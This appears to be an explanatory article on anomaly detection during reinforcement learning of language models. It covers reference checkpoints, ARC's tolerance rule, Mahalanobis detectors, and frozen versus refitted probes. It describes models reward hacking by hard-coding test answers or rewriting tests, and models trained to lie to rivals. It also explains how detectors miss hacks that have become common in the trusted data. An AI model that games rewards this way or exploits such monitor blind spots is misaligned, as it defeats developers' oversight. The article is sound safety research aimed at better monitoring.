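# Choosing the reference model for anomaly detection during reinforcement learning

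## Why a detector needs a baseline, and why training disturbs it

Anomaly detection flags cases that differ from a record of normal ones. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning can use it to catch the model earning reward in ways they did not intend. A detector compares each new output, or the computation inside the model that led to it, with examples that the developers accept as normal, and it raises an alarm when the difference is large. The baseline for that comparison, called the reference, consists of a particular set of model weights, a set of trusted cases, the detector fitted to them, and the alarm threshold. A reference is easier to supply for a finished model than for one in training, because training changes the weights at every step, and the developers want many of those changes.

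### One programming problem, two ways to pass

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a reward function scores the attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the model is called the policy when it is treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

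Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models in this way on programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. One problem is to write a function that returns the nth digit of the positive integers written in order (1234567891011...). The prompt gives two examples: for n = 3 the answer is 3, and for n = 11 the answer is 0, the second digit of 10. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that passes either the full test suite or just the examples in the prompt earns another 3. A program that returns 3 when n is 3 and 0 for every other n therefore earns the full 3.5 without solving the problem.

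Suppose a model trains on many problems of this kind and may run its code before submitting it. In some rollouts it debugs by reading the error, finding the faulty line and repairing it. In others it special-cases the tests, as the two-answer program does. Deng and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same problem by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that of 16 rollouts, their default number per problem, three reach a correct program by debugging, one special-cases the tests, and twelve compile but fail. The mean reward is 1.25. Each failure receives a training signal of about −0.6, while the debugged solutions and the special-cased program all receive about +1.7.

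Reward hacking is earning high measured reward in a way that fails the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that the reward only partly specifies the developers' aim, so training reinforces a hack just as it would reinforce a real solution. The paper's list of known hacks includes special-casing test inputs, deleting tests and exiting early with a success status. A hack can also start out rare. Among the rollouts that passed only the visible examples, Deng and colleagues found that ordinary wrong algorithms were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

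### The normal reason for a behaviour

A few extra tests would expose the two-answer program. On larger tasks, the developers may have no better test than the reward itself, and a reward of 3.5 looks the same however the model earned it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to tell the difference by examining the model's internal process. It flags an output when that process differs from the one the model uses on trusted cases.

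The proposal comes from Paul Christiano and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mainly theoretical research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at what a model knows) explains it with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the training examples, the diamond appears to stay put because it does stay put, and the normal reason for the model's prediction is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture is unchanged, but the normal explanation no longer covers it because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The strategy is to find the normal reason for a behaviour on a set of cases without tampering, then check whether the same reason still applies in each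 new case.

For the coding model, the behaviour is "the submitted program passes the tests" and the normal reason is that the program solves the problem. An unusual input is not necessarily an anomaly in this sense. The detector should raise an alarm if the model special-cases a problem, even an ordinary one, but not if it handles a strange problem in an ordinary way.

Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes a mechanistic anomaly detection task as a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is normal "by assumption", and a distribution of untrusted inputs to classify. He says the field has no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. ARC's formal notion of an explanation is unfinished, so working detectors rely on proxies. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection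 for "Quirky" Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activations on trusted questions and measured how far the activations on a new question were from that set. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, repeatedly made small changes to the trained weights and checked whether the model's loss on a new output rose and fell together with its loss on trusted samples. If the losses move together, the same mechanism is probably behind both; otherwise, the trusted samples don't account for the new output.

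The results so far are mixed. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keenan and colleagues report 0.98 or better in language models across several kinds of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and a trigger sets off. Johnston and colleagues trained two models to answer correctly for one group of named characters and by a faulty rule of thumb for another. They fitted detectors on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions of both kinds. Some detectors did well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none did well across every model and task. In both studies the experimenters planted the anomaly themselves, so they knew which cases were clean.

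The approach may also fail in principle. It relies on cheating being a different mechanism from doing the task, but there may be no efficient way to tell two different mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the Fermat test for prime numbers as the nearest thing to a troubling case. The test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime and pass because of a string of coincidences. Better tests separate the two, but someone who had only the Fermat test would have no obvious way to find one. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test. He still gave only perhaps a 20% chance that such tests exist in general, in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. This is a worst-case worry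 about very capable systems. Recalling two memorized answers is probably easier to distinguish from working out an algorithm, though the uneven results on simple faulty heuristics leave some doubt.

### ARC's tolerance rule

A trusted set may contain a few bad cases that nobody noticed, and a behaviour usually has many reasons at once. ARC therefore proposes a rule with some tolerance in it. In the simplest version, a behaviour on the trusted set has N separate reasons, which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. The team does not know which of them are bad. It does believe that the bad ones together make up only a small share of the behaviour, and it chooses a constant ε above that share. A set S of reasons is then "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour:

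sum of p_k over the reasons k in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

Any plausibly good set might be the complete list of good reasons, so the team checks each new case against the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. If that set fails to explain the case, the team assumes that the behaviour came about for an abnormal reason and flags it.

This example applies the rule to the coding model, with ε set at 1% and "passes the tests" as the behaviour. The shares below are invented for illustration.

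| Reason for passing | Share of trusted passes | Share explained without it | May a plausibly good set omit it? | New case with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tests | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes | Flagged |
| Special-casing the tests | 3% | 97% | No | Not flagged |
| Debugging from error messages | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes | Flagged |

If special-casing accounts for 0.5% of the passes in the trusted set, the remaining reasons explain 99.5%, which is above the required 99%. Those reasons therefore form a plausibly good set that cannot explain a new special-cased program, so the detector flags it. If special-casing accounts for 3%, the remaining reasons explain only 97%. Every plausibly good set then has to include special-casing and can explain the new program, so the detector does not flag it. The detector would also flag a program that passes because of debugging if debugging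 accounted for only 0.5% of the trusted passes, because the calculation depends on how common a reason is and not on whether it is good.

When a single reason lies behind each new case, the rule flags the case if that reason's share of the trusted behaviour is at most ε. It therefore misses a hack that is common enough in the trusted set and flags a legitimate skill that is rare enough there. Changing ε only trades one error for the other. To catch the hack at 3%, the team must raise ε to at least 3%, and the rule then also flags every honest skill that accounts for less than 3% of the passes. Several different hacks that add up to 3% would be easier to catch than one, since the rule could still leave out each of them separately if none exceeded 1%.

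ARC acknowledges the false alarms and gives an extreme example. If ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors produce the behaviour, then a new case that depends on any single factor looks no different from tampering. Christiano considers such errors mild, and suggests either using a smaller ε or asking the AI for plans whose reasons match the normal mixture more closely. He worries more about good solutions of a wholly new kind, for which he sketches a remedy with two sensors. The rule must also restrict what counts as a reason. Reasons have to behave like terms in a sum, each of which is either included whole or left out. If the search could pick out individual cases as good or bad, it could reach the same verdict on any case, which would make the test useless.

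Existing detectors do not compute these shares. Teams are not given the values p₁ to p_N, and the distance and correlation methods each use a score and a threshold instead. These methods probably have the same difficulty in a less clear-cut form, since trusted cases influence what counts as normal roughly in proportion to their number.

### When the hack arrives during training

ARC's diamond example starts from a dataset in which the diamond always appears safe because it is safe, and the tolerance rule relaxes that assumption only as far as ε. Keenan and colleagues likewise give the defender one fixed set of trained weights and samples on which the model is "known to behave normally". A team might verify this for a finished model by checking it carefully. During reinforcement learning, successful rollouts are the most convenient source of trusted cases, but the model may be gaming the reward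 that marks them as successful.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hacking can get through a filter of that kind. The task gives a model an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks the answer in another, and the model can rewrite both. The measured reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate check, hidden from the model, records whether the arithmetic is right, and a hack is a rollout that passes the test with wrong arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked attempts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2% were hacks. They used this collection as training data, but a monitoring team could easily build a trusted set in the same way. With ε at 1%, the rule would fail on that set, because an explanation that leaves out the hacks would cover only 98.8% of the passes, short of the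 required 99%, and a new hack would therefore count as normal. A reference's contamination is the share of reward hacking among the cases it treats as normal, which here is about 1.2%.

Models that Khalifa and colleagues first trained on the filtered collection began reinforcement learning with almost no hacking, yet in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacking peaked at 80 to 90% of rollouts. But of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even after training on the contaminated collection. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could reach onset much later than one with a lower rate. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem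 all shifted the onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed.

The shares p₁ to p_N in the tolerance rule therefore depend on when in training they are measured. Suppose that debugging and special-casing each account for 0.5% of passes before reinforcement learning begins, and that halfway through the run debugging has reached 20% and special-casing 3%. With ε at 1% and a trusted set from the starting checkpoint, the detector flags both, so the team spends most of its time investigating a skill that it was trying to teach. With a trusted set from the halfway checkpoint, the detector flags neither, so it misses the special-cased programs. The team can tell the two apart only with information that the shares do not contain, such as an independent check on which of the new successes are real.

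A more recent ARC essay, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a hoped-for pipeline that begins by monitoring training to detect structure as it is added to the model. This research plan leaves open what a team with today's detectors should compare a half-trained model against.

A team has three main options for the reference model. A frozen reference is a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning and never changed, so anything the model learns afterwards, good or bad, may look abnormal. A rolling reference is continually updated to follow the current policy, without an audit before each update. This keeps new skills from triggering alarms, but it can also make reward hacking look normal. In a chained audit, a checkpoint becomes the new reference only after the team has vetted it, usually against the previous reference, so the detector's baseline is only as reliable as the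 audits that led to it.

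## Deciding what the reference holds fixed

A monitoring team could use the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as a reference in several ways. Suppose the coding model is halfway through its run and submits a program that special-cases the tests. The team could give the text of that program to the old checkpoint and record how the old checkpoint processes it. Or it could record the halfway model's own activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model writes the program, and compare them with activations that the old checkpoint produced on trusted cases. The two procedures may give different results for the same program.

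The reference has four parts that the team can freeze or update separately: the weights, the trusted set, the fitted detector and the threshold. The weights turn text into activations. The detector summarises the trusted set's activations, for example by their average and spread, and scores each new case against that summary.

The trusted set could contain only prompts, or it could also contain answers that the team has checked. With only prompts, the current policy generates new answers each time the team refits the detector, and some of those answers may now be hacks. With checked answers, the policy only processes stored text, so no new hacks can enter the set. However, the policy might no longer generate those answers itself, so its activations on them may reveal little about how it writes programs now.

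### Four arrangements

Four parts with two settings each give sixteen combinations, and the four in this table cover most of what a team would want to do. In every row, the threshold has the same setting as the detector, although a team can also reset the threshold alone.

| Arrangement | Source of the activations | What the team fits the detector on | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
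|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model re-reads the outputs | Old checkpoint, given the policy's text | Old checkpoint's activations on the old trusted set | Text that the old model processes in an unusual way | A new internal reason behind familiar-looking text |
| Old detector on new activations | Current policy | Old checkpoint's activations on the old trusted set | Any shift in the policy's activations that the old detector measures | Whether a hack, a new skill or general drift caused the shift |
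| Detector refitted on old prompts | Current policy | Current policy's activations on the old trusted prompts | New cases that the policy handles differently from the old prompts | A change that affects old prompts and new tasks alike |
| Detector refitted on recent rollouts | Current policy | Current policy's activations on its own rollouts | Rollouts that are unusual for the policy now | A hack that has become common |

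When the old model re-reads the outputs, the measuring setup stays the same throughout training, so scores from step 100 and step 2,000 are on the same scale. The team can also compare the probabilities that the old and current models give to each action, which requires no activations. But this arrangement gives up much of what makes the detection mechanistic, because the team wants to know how the policy came to write a program, and the old model's activations show how the old model reads it. If the policy recalls memorized answers and disguises them as ordinary code, the old model may process that code in an ordinary way.

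Scoring the policy's own activations with the old detector lets the team monitor how the policy produces its outputs. This works only if the activations keep their meaning, so that a large value in some direction still represents what it did before training. Refitting the detector on the old prompts removes that dependence, because any drift that affects all cases equally also moves the new average. But if the policy has begun to special-case the trusted problems as well, refitting also hides that change. If the team instead refits the detector on recent rollouts, usually over a moving window, they no longer compare the policy with its past at all.

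### One activation, two verdicts

The Mahalanobis distance is a common way to score how far an activation lies from a trusted set. It measures distance from the trusted average in units of the trusted spread, and it takes into account which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. For an activation x, a trusted mean μ and a trusted covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

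In two dimensions, if both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, this becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose a coding model's activations have two coordinates. The first is high when the model attends closely to the test inputs, and the second is high when it attends to the rule in the problem. In the old checkpoint's trusted solutions, the two usually go together, with a correlation of ρ = 0.8. A program that special-cases the tests produces the activation (2, −2), meaning high attention to the tests and low attention to the rule. Each coordinate is only two standard deviations from its mean, but the combination is rare, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 14.4/0.36 = 40. If the trusted activations are normally distributed, 1% of them have a squared distance above 9.21. A threshold there flags the special-cased program but not an honest solution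 at (2, 2), whose squared distance is 4.4.

Suppose the team refits the detector halfway through training and finds that the two coordinates are now independent (ρ = 0). The same activation then has a squared distance of 8 and passes. The correlation could have disappeared because the model learned a useful skill, such as studying a failed test without going over the whole problem again, or because the refitting data contained hacks. If 10% of the refitting cases are at (2, −2) and the rest keep their old pattern, the hack has a squared distance of 7.2 under the new mean and covariance, so it also passes. At 5%, the squared distance would be 12.7 and the detector would still flag it.

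The old detector can fail in the same example. If training reverses the sign of the second coordinate everywhere and later layers adjust to match, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the honest solution moves from (2, 2) to (2, −2). The old detector gives it a score of 40, while a detector refitted with the new correlation of −0.8 gives it 4.4. Real drift is less tidy than a sign change, but the old detector cannot distinguish a new coordinate system from a new way of solving the problem.

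### The trusted set decides what counts as unusual

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, on questions with named characters. An earlier version of their datasets had only "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for faulty ones, so a detector fitted on Alice's questions could do well by detecting any name other than Alice. To prevent this, they used 16 names of each type. They took the trusted questions from the easiest quarter and gave them four Alice-like names, then tested on the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each type. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made the Mahalanobis detector worse, or at least no better, on every dataset except modular addition, so some of its earlier success had probably come from the names.

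The detectors also differed in what they measured. Some used activations directly, while others used attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if the experimenters altered a particular part of the model. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted cases are around a new case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues fitted most detectors on trusted data only, but the quantum entropy detector also used the unlabelled test cases to find directions in which those cases vary more than the trusted ones. The averages over datasets were as follows.

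| Detector | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages combine very different results. Across all detectors, the mean AUROC on squaring numbers was 0.962 for Mistral and 0.971 for Llama. On questions about city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, about chance, even though Llama had learned to answer those questions differently for the two groups. On judging the sentiment of a text, the averages were near chance for both models. Changing the formula made little difference when the activations were the same. Mahalanobis and local outlier factor scores had a correlation of 0.97 across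 datasets and layers. The correlation between activation-based and attribution-based detectors was 0.60, so a team that wants a second opinion would do better to measure something else, such as attributions, than to fit another detector to the same activations.

A trusted set can also be a poor reference if its correct answers happen to differ from those of the cases being tested. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy cases and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so nearly every hard case differed from the trusted set, whichever character it named. The average AUROC on Mistral for these questions was 0.524, and the Mahalanobis detector fell to 0.464 when averaged over layers. But Mistral's detectors did well on the population questions, which had an equally extreme shift, so the shift doesn't fully explain the poor results.

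The same fine-tuned weights produced both the trusted and the test activations in all of these experiments. The results therefore apply to a detector fitted on the model it monitors, with no training in between.

### Refitting changes the detector too

If a team refits its detector at every checkpoint and the results get worse, the model may have changed, or the new fit may have come out differently. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) measured how much the fit alone can affect results by comparing conditions in which the weights stayed the same.

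The experiment is a small game in which a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. Jayabahu used a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the true bit from the model's final-layer activations just before the answer. He fitted it on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the rival cases backwards.

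Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B 1,000 times. When he refitted the probe for each of the 14 versions other than the default, its AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted to the default version and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. The gap was largest for the most forceful instruction, on which the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies, so the usual check on trusted data would have revealed no problem with either.

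Write A(m, d) for the AUROC of a detector d on a model m, where 0 marks the original condition and 1 the new one. The change that a refitting team observes has two parts:

A(m₁, d₁) − A(m₀, d₀) = [A(m₁, d₁) − A(m₁, d₀)] + [A(m₁, d₀) − A(m₀, d₀)].

The first bracket compares two detectors on the same activations, and the second compares one detector's performance on the old and new activations. The refitted probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 on the default instruction to 0.080 on the most forceful one. Of that 0.918 drop, 0.906 comes from the change of detector and only 0.012 from the change in activations. Someone with only the refitted numbers could easily have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

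Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread either. Two versions of the model both deceived rivals about 80% of the time, but their refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across the 12 pairs of versions with deception rates within 5 percentage points of each other, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs in which it had scored both versions.

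Jayabahu traces the problem to the fitting data. In every conversation with an ally, the true bit is also the answer the game calls for. A probe that predicts either one fits these conversations equally well, but the two are opposites in conversations with a rival. Similarly, in a trusted set of honest programs, the programs that pass the tests are also the ones that solve the problem, so a classifier fitted to separate them from failures might track either property. A Mahalanobis detector has no labels to confuse in this way, but it treats whatever the trusted cases have in common as normal, as happened with the character names.

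The gap closes if the fitting data include cases in which the two properties differ. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Probes fitted only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 over three training runs, while probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000. The second group also had about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the better labels. Getting those labels also requires known examples of deception, which a team may not have if it hasn't yet caught its policy lying.

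### When freezing fails

The prompt experiment was an easy test for the frozen probe, because the weights and the game stayed the same. The activations did vary with the instruction. At the final layer they differed from the default by an average of 24% of their length with allies and 36% with rivals, but these differences apparently had little effect on the probe.

Freezing did much worse on a different task. Jayabahu took probes fitted on both kinds of conversation in the original game and applied them to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first is shorter. On the Gemma model he had trained with reinforcement learning, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The comparison is rough, because he scored the two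 kinds of probe on different sets of conversations, and this model deceived rivals in only 23.5% of cases on the new task.

In a related test, Jayabahu fitted a probe on problems that all used a "more than" rule, so the bit always matched which of the two quantities was larger. When he reversed the rule, the frozen probe continued to follow the larger quantity and its AUROC dropped to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, while a refitted probe read the bit perfectly. A policy that learns to debug during reinforcement learning may likewise face problems unlike any in the old trusted set, and a frozen detector could then be consistently wrong.

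Jayabahu's results come from one controlled game with single-token answers. His comparison of frozen and refitted probes varied the prompt, whereas a training monitor must handle changing weights. He did not test whether a different default instruction would have changed the result. The experiment shows that refitting alone can produce a huge apparent change, but not how often this happens between training checkpoints.

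### Readings from reinforcement learning runs

An appendix to Jayabahu's paper tracks probe readings across three reinforcement learning runs of Llama-3.1-8B, with 41 checkpoints in one run and 36 in each of the others. At the final layer, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the policy was lying to rivals 93.8%, 98.6% and 96.9% of the time in the three runs, then fell quickly. In one run it was 0.828 when the policy lied 95.9% of the time and 0.372 at 96.4%. In the middle layers, the true bit remained readable, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 1.000 at every checkpoint.

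The reference therefore also fixes the layer that a detector reads. A team monitoring the final layer would have seen perfect results for most of training and then a reversal near the end, which a check at an early checkpoint would not have predicted. These readings do not compare frozen with refitted probes, so they cannot show which would have worked better during the run.

The closest evidence for that comparison comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They used public checkpoints of an Olmo model that its developers had trained by GRPO on a coding reward. Their probe read which item a prompt had paired with which name. Over the course of training, its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was fitted only on the base model, but to 0.792 when it was refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the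 loss. The rest could mean that the later model holds the information less clearly, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim to separate these. They studied one model's training run and did not try to detect reward hacking.

A frozen probe can stay accurate during reinforcement learning. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from the given facts. The model learned to make the claim even when it was false. On the simpler version of the puzzles, a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still tell whether the statement followed after the model's honesty had collapsed. This setup is much closer to reward hacking than the pairing task is, and the result is encouraging for the old detector. But a truth probe is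 fitted to a specific target known in advance, while an anomaly detector has to notice a hack that nobody has described.

Larger gaps appear when developers use the probe in training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), refitted probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 on arithmetic puzzles, including where the original probe had dropped to 0.57, close to chance (0.5). Some of the runs trained the model through the probe, which pushes the activations away from whatever the probe measures. A detector used only for monitoring doesn't create this pressure, so these figures probably overstate the gap for such a detector.

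"Refitted" can also mean either of two procedures. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes between continuing to train a probe from its current weights after each model update and retraining it from scratch. Retraining from scratch discards any link to the earlier version of the detector, so it seems more prone to the jumps that Jayabahu found. Continuing from the current weights may give smoother readings, though these could still drift a long way over many updates.

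Jayabahu recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting it beside the refitted results. For a training monitor, this means running a frozen detector and a refitted one on the same activations. If the frozen detector raises many alarms and the refitted one raises few, the policy may have drifted or learned a skill, or it may now hack on the trusted prompts too. If both flag the same rollout, drift that affects every case equally is a less likely cause. Someone still has to check the rollouts to identify a hack, but the comparison indicates which ones to check first.

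### A stale threshold behind a good ranking

The AUROC figures so far don't depend on the threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if training adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the number of alarms at a fixed threshold may change enormously. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

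In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the scores had followed a bell curve, an upward shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would have been enough to cause that rise. The opposite error, flagging too few prompts, is harder to notice. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, alarms on harmless prompts fell to about a twentieth of their former rate, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUROC again hardly moved, and a team watching only the number of alarms might have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

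How far the threshold drifts depends on the update. Turning a base model into one that follows instructions usually moved the threshold a lot. Ravulapalli and Chadha identify the step from the preference-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B to its final version as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That step raised false alarms by a factor of only 1.06. This is reassuring, but the result comes from one model, and a run that teaches a policy new ways to write code could change its activations more.

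This part of the reference takes little work to repair. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them again, which required no new labels or probe. In all nine cases of their first group of updates, this brought false alarms back to within a few percent of the target rate. A monitoring team could do the same at every checkpoint and leave the old detector unchanged.

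The repair requires a clean trusted set. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% limit, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so a few prompts determine it. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They chose those prompts to do the most damage, and accidental contamination would usually do less. Still, about 1.2% of the passing solutions in Khalifa and colleagues' filtered collection were hacks, or twelve in a thousand. If a detector worked well enough to rank all twelve above the honest solutions, resetting the threshold on that collection would put it among the hacks' scores, and the detector would then miss most new hacks like them.

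## Calibrating on the checkpoint before reinforcement learning

A team that chooses a frozen reference calibrates its detector before the run begins. It saves the starting checkpoint, has the checkpoint attempt a set of programming problems, and checks the solutions with tests that the reward function does not use. The solutions that pass become the trusted set. The team records the checkpoint's activations on these solutions, fits the detector to most of them, and uses the rest to set a threshold, such as one that flags 1% of good solutions. During the run, it scores every new rollout against this fixed record.

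The main advantage of this reference is that it predates anything the model learns during the run, so hacks that appear later cannot enter the trusted set or shift the detector's average, however common they become. The team also needs only one audit and can take its time over it. Slow changes also add up when measured against a fixed reference. If training moves an activation by 0.01 standard deviations per step, always in the same direction, a comparison with the previous step reveals almost nothing, but after 500 steps a comparison with the frozen reference shows a shift of five standard deviations.

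### A trusted policy in traffic and epidemic simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a benchmark called Polynomaly, an early test of a trusted baseline. They trained neural networks to drive cars in simulated traffic and to set social-distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic. In each task, the training reward, or proxy, differed from the true reward, which measured what the designers cared about. For cars merging onto a highway, one proxy rewarded high average velocity instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars on the ramp so that traffic on the main road stayed fast, which left the passengers in the merging cars stuck.

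To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and estimated each one's true reward from 5 to 32 rollouts. One author labelled every policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. The detector is given one trusted policy, which people have verified earns an acceptable but not maximal reward. It classifies whole policies, which is easier than finding a single hacked rollout among thousands of normal ones.

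To score an unknown policy, the detector lets it run and stops at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every step in the epidemic. At each stop it takes the state that the unknown policy has reached and compares what the two policies would do there. Let P be the unknown policy's probabilities over actions in that state, Q the trusted policy's, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

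JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over actions of P(a) log(P(a)/M(a)). The other measure is

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√dP − √dQ)²,

which is the square of what textbooks usually call the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the policies agree completely.

In the epidemic, a policy can increase, maintain or decrease the restrictions. Suppose that on some day the trusted policy has an 80% chance of maintaining them, the unknown policy has an 80% chance of increasing them, and each policy has a 10% chance of taking each of its other two actions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, using natural logarithms, is then 0.31 out of a possible 0.69, and the Hellinger measure is 0.33 out of a possible 1. The detector combines the values from all the stops by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). Pan and colleagues report these AUROCs as percentages,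 so 50% is chance.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, too small an area measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, velocity instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
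| COVID response, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The good results are also uncertain because there are so few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so a detector that scored 88.9% ordered 24 of the 27 pairs correctly. A different score for one acceptable policy could change that figure by up to 33 points. The 45.2% on the COVID task is 19 of 42 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

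The choice between mean and range mattered most on the COVID task. A policy whose distance from the trusted policy is 0.02 on 190 days and 0.33 on ten has a mean distance of about 0.04 and a range of 0.31. A policy with a constant distance of 0.05 has a higher mean but a range of zero. The larger COVID policy tightened restrictions much sooner than the smaller one. Such a short, sharp disagreement might explain why the range worked better on this task, but thirteen policies are too few to be confident.

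Polynomaly used small or medium-sized networks as its trusted policies, not earlier checkpoints of the policies under test. The benchmark therefore measures whether distance from a weaker, trained policy reveals hacking, but not how a detector would behave as a policy diverges from its own earlier checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint would have been a poor reference in these simulations because the networks start out acting more or less at random. A language model already writes reasonable code before reinforcement learning, so its starting checkpoint is more like the trusted policies in Polynomaly.

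The method carries over to language models easily, because the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the old checkpoint supplies probabilities for the next word. But the detector always compares the two policies in states that the unknown policy reached. If a new skill leads that policy into states the trusted one never reached, such as the middle of a long debugging session, the trusted policy's probabilities there may be uninformative, and the distance will be large for a harmless reason.

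### Good solutions that look like tampering

ARC worked through this problem with its example of the diamond in the vault. The diamond can appear safe on camera in three ways: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors. If the trusted cases contain no robbery attempts, the normal reason for the diamond to appear safe is that nobody tried to steal it. ARC thinks its strategy could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But the strategy may also distinguish a clever defence from the absence of a robbery attempt, in which case it flags the defence too.

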